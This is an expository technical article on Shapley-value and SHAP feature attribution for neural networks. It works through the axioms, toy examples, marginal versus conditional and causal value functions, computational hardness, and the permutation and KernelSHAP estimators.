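# Shapley-value attribution as a global explanation of neural networks

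## Shapley values and what they say about a network

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, a paper in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by acting together. Machine-learning researchers now treat the inputs of a trained model as the players and the model's output as the payoff, and they read each input's share as a measure of how much that input mattered. They average the shares over many cases to rank the inputs for the model as a whole.

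For this purpose, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x1, x2, ..., xn and returns a number f(x), such as a predicted price or the score of one class in a classifier. Its layers of units compute weighted sums and pass them through simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. A feature is one input of the network, or a group of inputs that the analyst treats as a single input, such as a patch of an image.

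In a neural network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others, so the weights don't show what each feature does the way a linear model's coefficients do. This means there is no obvious answer to how much a feature x2 contributed to a given output. The Shapley value is one way to define a definite answer.

### The game and the formula

A cooperative game consists of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. The number v(S) is what the coalition's members can win on their own. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) includes the example of a market for gloves. One player owns a left glove and two players own a right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless, so any coalition with the left glove and at least one right glove is worth 1,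 and every other coalition is worth 0. The problem is how the three players should split the dollar.

Shapley lets the players arrive one at a time in random order, credits each with the amount by which their arrival raises the coalition's worth, and averages over all the orders. The owner of a right glove adds a dollar only if they arrive after the owner of the left glove and before the owner of the other right glove. That happens in one of the six orders, so each right-glove owner gets 1/6 of a dollar and the left-glove owner gets the remaining 2/3. Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

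The usual formula is the same average, grouped by who has already arrived:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The right-hand bracket is what i adds by joining S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The players before i can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

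These weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over coalitions (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*). Picking a coalition size from 0 to n − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then picking a coalition of that size at random gives the same distribution. Each small or large coalition therefore carries far more weight than each medium-sized one. With 20 players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, while the 92,378 coalitions of size nine together carry the same 1/20.

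To apply this to a network, we treat the features as the players and define a value function v, which gives the worth of the network's output when only a given coalition of features is present. Glove owners can go to market without the others, but a network needs a number in every input slot, so somebody has to choose what goes in the slots of the missing features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of feature-scoring methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard the value function as often the most consequential choice in the procedure. The crudest option is to put 0 in every empty slot, which is good enough for a first calculation.

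### A network with three features

Take the function

f = 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. This is a very small network: x1 passes straight through with a weight of 2, and one hidden unit responds only when x2 and x3 together exceed 1. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 2 + 1 = 3. With missing features set to 0, the eight coalitions have these values:

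| Features present | Input to the network | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining either of the other features alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

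Feature x1 adds 2 to every coalition it can join (2 − 0 three times, and 3 − 1 once), so its score is 2. Feature x2 adds nothing to the empty coalition or to x1 alone, but adds 1 to x3 alone and 1 to the pair x1, x3. Its score is therefore 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/3 · 1 = 0.5. By symmetry, x3 also scores 0.5. Counting orderings gives the same result with less arithmetic, because x2 adds 1 exactly when x3 arrives before it, which happens in three of the six orders.

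The scores 2, 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 3, the full output. Two simpler methods give scores that don't. Deleting one feature at a time from the full input lowers the output by 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 4 because the hidden unit's contribution is counted twice. Adding one feature at a time to an empty input raises the output by 2, 0 and 0, which sum to 2 because the hidden unit's contribution isn't counted at all. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, sort many older importance measures into these two groups. They note that deleting features one at a time makes two perfectly correlated features both look unimportant, however informative they are, since the remaining one supplies the same information.

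*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a starker example, in which the "model" is the logical expression (1 OR 1). If either value is hidden, the result is still certainly 1, so judging by deletion, neither value matters, which is absurd. If a hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4 when both are hidden and 1 once either is known. The Shapley value splits this rise of 1/4 evenly, assigning 1/8 to each.

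### Why this rule and not another

Averaging over orders sounds reasonable, but so do plenty of other recipes, and they don't agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Nobody has an answer key for such disputes. The case for the Shapley value rests instead on four conditions, or axioms, that a division of credit might reasonably have to meet:

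- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that meets these conditions in every game. His own list had only three axioms. According to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the original efficiency axiom also covered players who contribute nothing, and later writers made that a separate condition.

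The three-feature network shows why only one rule satisfies the axioms. Its function f is the sum of two terms, and each term defines its own game. In the game for 2·x1, x2 and x3 are null players, so x1 gets the full 2. In the game for the ReLU term, x1 is a null player, x2 and x3 are symmetric, and efficiency fixes their total at 1, so each gets 0.5. By linearity, the scores for f are the sums of the scores from the two games, which gives the same 2, 0.5 and 0.5 as before without using the formula.

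Any game can similarly be written as a sum of pieces, one for each coalition. Each piece adds a fixed amount (possibly negative) when all the members of its coalition are present, and zero otherwise. The axioms require each piece to be divided equally among those members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from these pieces, which they called interactions, gave every feature an equal share of each interaction it took part in, and proved that the result was the Shapley value. In the OR example, each value alone has a piece of 1/4 and the pair has a piece of −1/4, so each value gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

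The equal split hides the interaction between x2 and x3. The network 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 has no interactions, but at the input (1, 1, 1) it has the same scores (2, 0.5 and 0.5) as the network with the hidden unit, in which x2 is useless without x3. Shapley values reduce eight coalition values to three scores, so nobody can recover the mechanism from the scores.

The uniqueness theorem is also easy to overstate, because it determines how to divide the credit for a given v but not which v to choose. Two analysts can satisfy all four axioms and still get different scores for the same prediction because they fill in missing features differently. Sarpong and Commey write that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

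### From game theory to SHAP

More than half a century passed before the rule became a common tool for explaining models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko took an important step in a 2010 paper, where they treated a single prediction as the payoff, estimated the scores by sampling random orders, and applied the method to eight kinds of classifier, including a small neural network.

One example is a passenger on the Titanic, an adult woman travelling third class. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, put her chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general, and her sex accounted for the increase. The neural network gave her a lower chance. According to the scores, the two models differed because third class counted much more heavily against her in the network.

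In another test, Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a neural network overfit an artificial data set in which every feature was irrelevant to the label. Its accuracy was 0.5, no better than always guessing the more common class. The method could still explain the network's predictions, because the network had learned something, even though what it had learned was worthless. Štrumbelj and Kononenko accepted this, since they held that an explanation should reveal what a model has learned, whether or not it is correct. A large Shapley score therefore shows that a feature matters to the network, and it is evidence about the world only to the extent that what the network learned is correct.

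The same two researchers later extended the approach to regression models, which predict quantities, in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014). Lundberg and Lee then made the idea popular with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a constant plus one term for each feature. Three already used Shapley's equations. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and two methods that pass credit backwards through a network's layers.

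Lundberg and Lee showed that, once the treatment of missing features is fixed, the Shapley values are the only explanation of this form that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the terms sum to the model's output. Missingness means a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that a feature's score does not go down if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition. With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

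Consistency is easier to defend than linearity. A ranking would be hard to use for anything if a feature could lose credit because the network had come to depend on it more. Linearity is natural enough for pooled winnings, but it is less obvious that a user of a neural network should insist on it.

They named their framework SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. A SHAP value is the Shapley value of a feature for one prediction of one model. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) dates the widespread use of such scores to the SHAP paper, although the idea was older.

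### One prediction and the whole network

A SHAP value is a local explanation, meaning that it applies to one input. The order of the features can change with the input, so the order at one input is not a ranking of their importance in the network as a whole. In the three-feature network, x1 comes first at (1, 1, 1) with a score of 2. At (0, 1, 1) the output is 1, the scores are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and x1 comes last.

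Sometimes people need a local explanation rather than a global one. *SHARC* (2026), a study of bank risk models, explains individual risk figures from moments of peak market stress, on the grounds that auditors want an account of a particular capital calculation and have little use for a summary of average behaviour. It leaves that summary to future work, as a possible aid to monitoring the model over time.

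A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. The usual way to get one from SHAP values is to calculate each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over many inputs. A related method, SAGE, divides the network's predictive performance, rather than its outputs, among the features. Both methods produce a single list of features ranked by importance.

People use such lists for different purposes. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) ranks the molecular and compositional features of tiny fat particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver. It computes the mean absolute SHAP for three models (none of them a neural network) and merges the results into a consensus ranking. Whitehouse and colleagues mention feature selection, which uses the ranking to choose which inputs to keep. Covert and colleagues use global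 scores for debugging, because the scores can help identify features whose data have become corrupted when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

These uses require different things of a ranking. An engineer who drops the bottom half of the features before training a new network needs the order to hold after retraining. A chemist who designs the next particle around the top feature needs the network to have learned something true about chemistry. The scores are just as easy to compute when it has not, as the overfitted Titanic network shows.

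To interpret such a ranking, a reader therefore needs to know how it was computed: what replaced the missing features, how the method approximated an average over too many coalitions to evaluate, and how it combined thousands of local scores into one list. The reader also needs to know whether the ranking is stable, since another sample, another training run or another equally accurate model might put a different feature first. If the same feature does keep coming first, the reader still has to work out what that shows about what the network has learned.

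## What it means to remove a feature

In the three-feature network, we replaced every missing feature with 0. Shapley's axioms don't specify what the replacement should be, and some of the scores depend on it. At the input (0, 1, 1), x1 scored 0 because its real value was the same as its replacement. If we use 0.5 as the replacement instead, x1 scores 2·(0 − 0.5) = −1 for the same network and input.

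The main options for removing a feature are a fixed baseline, two kinds of average over the data, and a family of causal definitions. Let x be the input to explain, S the coalition, and R the remaining features, which are missing. Let x_S be the values of x for the features in S, X a data point drawn at random, and E the average over such draws.

### A fixed baseline

The simplest option is to choose one replacement value for each feature, collect these values in a list b, and define

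v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, call the result Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies their list of axioms, which is longer than Shapley's and concerns the model f itself rather than v. For example, a feature that f ignores must score 0, and a temperature must get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

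The theorem still does not specify the baseline b. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. If a bank has refused someone a loan, it can choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant. Age then scores 0, and the whole attribution goes to features the applicant could change. But somebody has to choose b, and everyone who reads the scores has to keep that choice in mind.

A poor baseline can distort the scores badly. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example f = w·(p − 2)·(q − 3), which equals w at p = 3, q = 4. The product is zero when p = 2 or q = 3, so those are natural "off" values, and using them as the baseline gives each feature a score of w/2. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the coalition values are 2w (neither present), −2w (p alone), −w (q alone) and w (both), so p scores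 −w and q scores 0.

The inputs to an image classifier have no obvious "off" value. Setting pixels to zero leaves black patches, setting them to an average value leaves grey patches whose borders can look like edges, and blurring them leaves the coarse shapes in place. Ren and colleagues measured how well masking removes information by splitting the model's output into interactions, the same pieces that Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from. They calculated the ratio of the interaction that survived masking, or appeared because of it, to the interaction present before, so perfect removal would give 0. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the ratio was 1.17 for zeros and 0.30 for averages. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, zeros did better, with 0.66 against 0.80 for averages.

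The proposed remedy is to learn the baseline values, searching for those that remove the most interaction without creating more. Learned baselines reduced the ratio to 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs. This is not very surprising, since the search targeted the property that the ratio measures. The reversal between the two data sets is more informative, because it means a constant that works for one network may not work for another.

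### Filling the gaps from the data

Instead of one replacement, an analyst can use many and average the outputs. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

In practice, the software copies the missing features from a row of a background sample, keeps the input's own values for the features in S, runs the network, and repeats this for the other rows. This gives the same scores as using each row in turn as the baseline and averaging the results. The missing features keep their usual relations to one another because they come from the same row, but they have no relation to the features in S. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the score of feature i is βᵢ·(xᵢ − μᵢ).

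The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

which averages only over data points that agree with the input on the features in S. Suppose the features include height and weight, and the input describes someone two metres tall. When height is present and weight is missing, the marginal version fills in the weights of people in general, and the conditional version fills in the weights of people who are two metres tall.

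The two definitions agree when the features are independent. Real features rarely are, and the scores can then differ a lot, even for a very simple model.

### A correlated pair

Let f = x1, so that the model passes on its first input and ignores the second. Suppose x1 and x2 both follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation ρ. For such a pair, the average of x1 among data points with a given x2 is ρ·x2. The coalition values are:

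| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | ρ·x2 |
| x1, x2 | x1 | x1 |

The only difference is in the third row. With two features there are two orders, each with weight 1/2. Under the marginal definition, x2 never adds anything, so x1 scores x1 and x2 scores 0. Under the conditional definition, x2 adds ρ·x2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. The scores are therefore

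φ₁ = x1 − ρ·x2/2 and φ₂ = ρ·x2/2

At the point (1, 1) with ρ = 0.9, the marginal scores are 1 and 0, and the conditional scores are 0.55 and 0.45, so conditional scoring gives nearly half the credit to x2, which the model ignores. At (0, 1) the output is 0, which is also its average, and both marginal scores are 0, but the conditional scores are −0.45 and 0.45. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output to 0.9, and then learning that x1 = 0 returns it to 0.

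The difference also appears in a global ranking. Over the whole distribution, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.80 and 0 with the marginal definition, and about 0.50 and 0.36 with the conditional one.

### How analysts obtain conditional values

The pair is easy because the conditional average has a formula. For real data nobody knows the conditional distribution, and the direct approach, averaging over the rows that match the input, soon fails. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each value in the input occurs nowhere else in the data, as is common with continuous measurements, the only matching row is the input itself. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score. They produced this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to a data set of 442 diabetes patients and ten features. Accepting near matches helps, but the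 scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) divides the better methods into those that generate plausible values for the missing features and those that predict the average output directly. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) presents one method of each kind.

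Their generative method uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a data point into a few hidden numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the data point from them. A third network, the masked encoder, receives only the features in S and learns to produce the hidden numbers that the first encoder would produce from the whole data point. To estimate v(S), the method draws hidden numbers from the masked encoder, reconstructs complete inputs from them, runs f on these inputs and averages the outputs. One trained generator works for every model that uses the same data.

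The second method relies on the fact that an average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance to the values it averages. Frye and colleagues train a new network g on masked inputs, with a special value such as −1 in the empty slots, to predict the full model's output. Training minimises the average of

( f(x) − g(x_S) )²

over data points and over coalitions drawn with the Shapley weights. The minimum is reached when g(x_S) equals the conditional value of S, so one run of g replaces a whole round of sampling. On the digits, the squared error was 0.0121 for this method, 0.0257 for the generator and 0.0448 for marginal filling. The error can't reach 0, because part of an input doesn't fix the output. On a small survey of drug use, where Frye and colleagues could compute the best possible figure, it was 0.0436, and g reached 0.0441. The drawback is that g has to be trained again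 for every model, and its mistakes go into the scores.

For ordinary tables, a separate predictor for each coalition tends to be more accurate than one shared network, but training hundreds of networks takes too long. TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, avoids this because it takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. Olsen and Christensen tested it on simulated data with eight correlated features, where they could calculate the true scores, and on five real data sets. It was the most accurate method in most cases and close to the best in the others, at a fraction of the running time. However, they used only small tables so that they could evaluate every coalition, and eight features make only 256.

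### What should a score describe?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal definition is the right one, and that efforts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates are misguided. They wrote the paper partly to stop such efforts.

The argument for the marginal value function distinguishes a feature of the world, such as a person's height, from the number entered into the model. An explanation of the model should describe how its output changes when the entered numbers change. Entering a different height does not change the weight entered, so if weight is the missing feature, it should keep its ordinary distribution. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, do(X = x) means setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X has that value. The marginal value function is exactly the average output after do(X_S = x_S)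 is applied to the model's inputs. The argument assumes only that a model's inputs cause its output, and requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

On this view, the 0.45 for x2 in the correlated pair is a mistake. It breaks none of Shapley's axioms, because they concern v, and x2 is not a null player in v when knowing it helps to predict x1. But people who ask for an explanation want to know about f, which ignores x2. Janzing and colleagues make the same point with two binary features that are always equal.

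Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took αⱼ·(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the true contribution of feature j, where αⱼ is the feature's coefficient. This is the marginal score, so conditional scores could only do worse.

Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists, including ones that aren't in the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from a US health survey with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed conditional scores for these four features and body mass index, which the model never received. Body mass index got a substantial share, and the other features' shares shrank.

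Frye and colleagues object to the inputs that marginal calculations create. For a handwritten digit, the calculation keeps some pixels and fills in the rest from another digit, which gives a jumble that looks like neither. Training never constrained the network's output on such pictures, so it could be anything. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that happens to label pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". If an explanation method replaces missing pixels with black, its explanation of a real dog photograph may largely reflect this quirk.

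Frye and colleagues tested how much harm it does to fill in removed features with values from other data points, as marginal Shapley scores do. They simulated data in which all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden bit, except in rare outliers, where the first five features copied the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal scores failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level, because the filled-in values had turned ordinary coalitions into outliers. Conditional scores, computed from the known distribution, were wrong far less often.

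They also have an argument from principle, which the correlated pair can illustrate. Let ρ = 1, so that x1 and x2 are always equal, and compare f = x1 with

h = x1 + 10·(x1 − x2)

The bracketed term is 0 for every real data point, so f and h always give the same output on real data. At (1, 1), the marginal scores are 1 and 0 for f, but 11 and −10 for h. The conditional scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models.

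Someone could exploit marginal scores to hide a link between a model's predictions and a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when the entry for sex was switched. The two versions agreed on more than 98.5% of the data and were equally accurate. The marginal score for sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional scores stayed much the same.

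Frye and colleagues call this hidden dependence, but the marginal score isn't wrong. The retrained network doesn't use the entry for sex, and it reaches nearly the same decisions through features that correlate with sex. An auditor can use the marginal score to check whether the network uses that entry, and the conditional score to check whether its decisions track sex. The conditional score can be large even for a network that never received the entry.

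Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. In the loan example, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their average values one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal score. This result follows from the formula, because in their logistic regression model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The example is still a fair illustration, since an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature that the model ignores.

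The other case is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero. Ranking the genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score. Where several genes carry similar information, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others (rankings that flip under retraining have a similar cause), and the conditional scores give the dropped genes some credit. But marginal scores did about as well when the researchers used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

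SAGE has a similar tension between its definition and its use in practice. In *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee define the method with conditional values for the removed features, because these keep the model's predictions closest to those of the full model on average. For an ideal classifier, the scores then measure how much information each feature carries about the label. In practice they use marginal values, and they warn that race may then score 0 even if the model depends on a correlated feature such as zip code.

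The marginal definition is easier to defend for a ranking meant to describe the network itself, because a network can't have learned to use an input it ignores. The objection about unrealistic inputs still applies, and it gets more serious as the features become more correlated. A conditional ranking describes the network and the data together, and the scores alone don't show how much is due to each.

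### Causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operation to the numbers entered into a model. It can also apply to the features themselves, so that a change in one feature affects whatever depends on it in the world. The value function becomes

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes this approach. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) call it do-Shapley in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* and replace f(X) with an outcome Y, such as a patient's pain level.

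The scores for the correlated pair now depend on why the features are correlated. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises x1 to 0.9 on average, and the scores at (1, 1) are 0.55 and 0.45. If x1 causes x2, or some third factor causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the scores are 1 and 0. All three explanations fit the same data, so more measurements of the pair won't show which is right. The analyst has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which.

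Witter and colleagues use the graph to calculate the scores with much less computation. If one feature affects the outcome only through another, changing the first makes no difference once the second is fixed. Many coalitions therefore have the same value, and the algorithm evaluates each group of equal coalitions only once. With d features there are between d and 2^d groups, depending on the graph. Witter and colleagues also prove that if the effect of setting each feature alone can be determined from the graph and the data, so can the effect of setting any coalition. An analyst can therefore check just the d single features before starting, though a wrong graph would still give wrong scores.

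Another way to use causal knowledge is to keep the conditional value function but restrict which orders count. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) do this for a model of colorectal cancer survival. Because genes influence the state of the disease, the researchers count only the orders in which genes come first. For the correlated pair, if x2 causes x1, only the order with x2 first remains, and the scores are 0.1 for x1 and 0.9 for x2. The method gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom and can reverse the ranking of variables. In one simulation, a variable went from half as important as another to twice as important. Van de Wiel and colleagues hold that marginal values don't suit this method, because anyone who accounts for the direction of an effect should also account for the correlation it produces.

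### What the software does

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but they found it hard to compute and approximated it with the marginal expectation. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, Lundberg later adopted the marginal expectation for its causal interpretation, not just as an approximation, and the most common open-source packages also use it.

According to SHAP's documentation, the package's explainer for neural networks averages over a background data set that the user supplies. For tree models, the documentation calls the marginal option "interventional", which has Janzing's meaning here and involves no causal graph. It recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows for this option. A small background sample adds noise. Users who want conditional values can use *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python. Its developers warn that marginal scores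 can mislead when features depend strongly on one another.

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. In 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues described the marginal version as dominant, while Olsen and Christensen wrote that the conditional version had become standard. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only conditional values, on the grounds that the alternatives give too much weight to a model's algebraic form. Recent work has made conditional and causal scores faster to compute, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement, which is about what a score should mean.

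If a SHAP ranking of a neural network is published without naming the value function, it most likely uses the marginal one, because the usual software does. A feature at the bottom of such a ranking may still predict the outcome very well if the network gets the same information from another input.

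## Computing Shapley values for a trained network

Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating all 2^n coalitions of n features. With the marginal value function, each coalition requires one run of the network per background row. With 20 features and 100 background rows, explaining a single input takes about 105 million runs, and a global ranking needs explanations of many inputs. An image divided into 64 patches has about 1.8 × 10^19 coalitions, which would take more than 580 years to evaluate at a billion per second.

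### Why there is no fast exact method

Some models don't require enumerating every subset of features. A linear model's marginal scores come directly from its coefficients, and decision trees have fast exact algorithms. For neural networks, complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast exact method works for all of them.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov et al., 2020) proved that if the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output. One half of the proof uses only the efficiency axiom, which requires the SHAP values to sum to f(x) minus the average output. Subtracting their sum from f(x) therefore gives the average.

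Computing a network's average output can require solving a hard counting problem. Take a logical formula with n yes/no variables and a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally likely, the average output times 2^n is the number of ways to make the formula true. Counting these is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. A fast way to compute SHAP values would give a fast way to solve all of them. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this argument to show that computing SHAP values is #P-hard even for a binarised network with a single hidden layer, where weights and units take only the values −1 and 1.

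The other half of the proof computes the Shapley values from average outputs. Suppose each feature independently keeps its actual value with probability q and otherwise takes a random value from its usual distribution. The average output is then a weighted sum of coalition values, where each coalition of size k has weight q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k). Repeating the calculation for n + 1 values of q gives n + 1 linear equations, which can be solved for the total value of all coalitions of each size. A feature's Shapley value can be calculated from these totals alone, computed once with that feature present and once with it missing.

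In practice, analysts use a finite background sample, so the average output is easy to compute and this argument no longer applies. But Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that computing Shapley values for neural networks remains hard even with a single fixed baseline, the simplest value function. For decision trees, they found that the baseline and marginal versions are easy to compute, while the conditional version is NP-hard.

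These results concern the worst case. Shapley values may be much easier to compute for a particular network, and one of the methods below takes advantage of that. Most of the others only approximate the values.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling is based on Shapley's description of players arriving in random order. The analyst supplies an input, a value function v and a number of orders m. For each random order, the method starts with every feature missing, switches the features to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes v. A feature's estimated score is the average of its m recorded changes. With n features, each order takes n + 1 evaluations of v and gives one measurement per feature. The estimates always sum to the difference between v with all features present and v with none, because the changes along each order sum to that difference.

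The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of sampled orders, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many orders. In the three-feature network 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1), at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0, x1 adds 2 in every order, so a single order gives its exact score. But x2 adds 1 if x3 comes before it and 0 otherwise, each with probability 1/2. The estimate for x2 has a standard error of 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000.

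Pairing every random order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Since x3 comes before x2 in exactly one of the two orders, a single pair gives x2 a score of exactly 0.5. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) gives the general rule that the variance is proportional to 1 + r, where r is the correlation between the measurements from the two orders. Here r is −1, so the variance is zero, as it is whenever interactions involve no more than two features. For a term that needs three features at once, r is −1/2, so reversal only halves the variance.

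Another option is to sample separately for each position a feature can have in the order. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes this as a form of stratified sampling. In the example, x2 always adds 0 in first place and 1 in last place, so only the middle place is uncertain. Dividing the sample equally among the three places cuts the variance to a third.

Permutation sampling needs no assumptions about the network, and its estimates are unbiased. But it uses each evaluation inefficiently, because a coalition's value affects only the scores of the feature just added and the feature added next.

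### Turning the problem into a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses every evaluation for all the features at once. It looks for numbers φ₁, ..., φₙ that predict the value of a coalition by simple addition. It chooses them to minimise

Σ w(|S|) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The numbers must also satisfy the efficiency axiom, which fixes their total. The weight for a coalition of size s is

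w(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee discovered while writing their paper that an equivalent result already existed in econometrics.

With three features, all the weights equal 1/3, so we can check this with ordinary least squares. By symmetry x2 and x3 get the same number b, and x1 gets 3 − 2b because the total is 3. The squared errors over the six coalitions sum to

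2·(2b − 1)² + 2b² + 2·(b − 1)²

which is smallest at b = 0.5. The scores are again 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The fit itself is poor in places. It predicts 0.5 for x2 alone, which is worth 0, and 2.5 for x1 and x2 together, which are worth 2. An additive formula can't reproduce an interaction, but its best-fitting coefficients are still the Shapley values.

The full regression would need every coalition, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to w and fits the regression to that sample. For each coalition it draws, the SHAP package also uses the complement, which contains exactly the features that the first one leaves out. Where the budget allows, the package includes every coalition of a given size instead of sampling them.

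*Shapley Values* (2025) points out that n − 1 suitably different coalitions are enough for exact scores if the features don't interact. If they do, the scores depend on which coalitions are sampled. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee proved that the estimates converge to the Shapley values, but could not prove that they are right on average for a given sample size. So they ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction of a census income model, and found virtually no bias and much less variance than in a version they had designed to be unbiased. *Shapley Values* adds that, for large samples, the errors follow a normal distribution, which is the usual basis for error bars.

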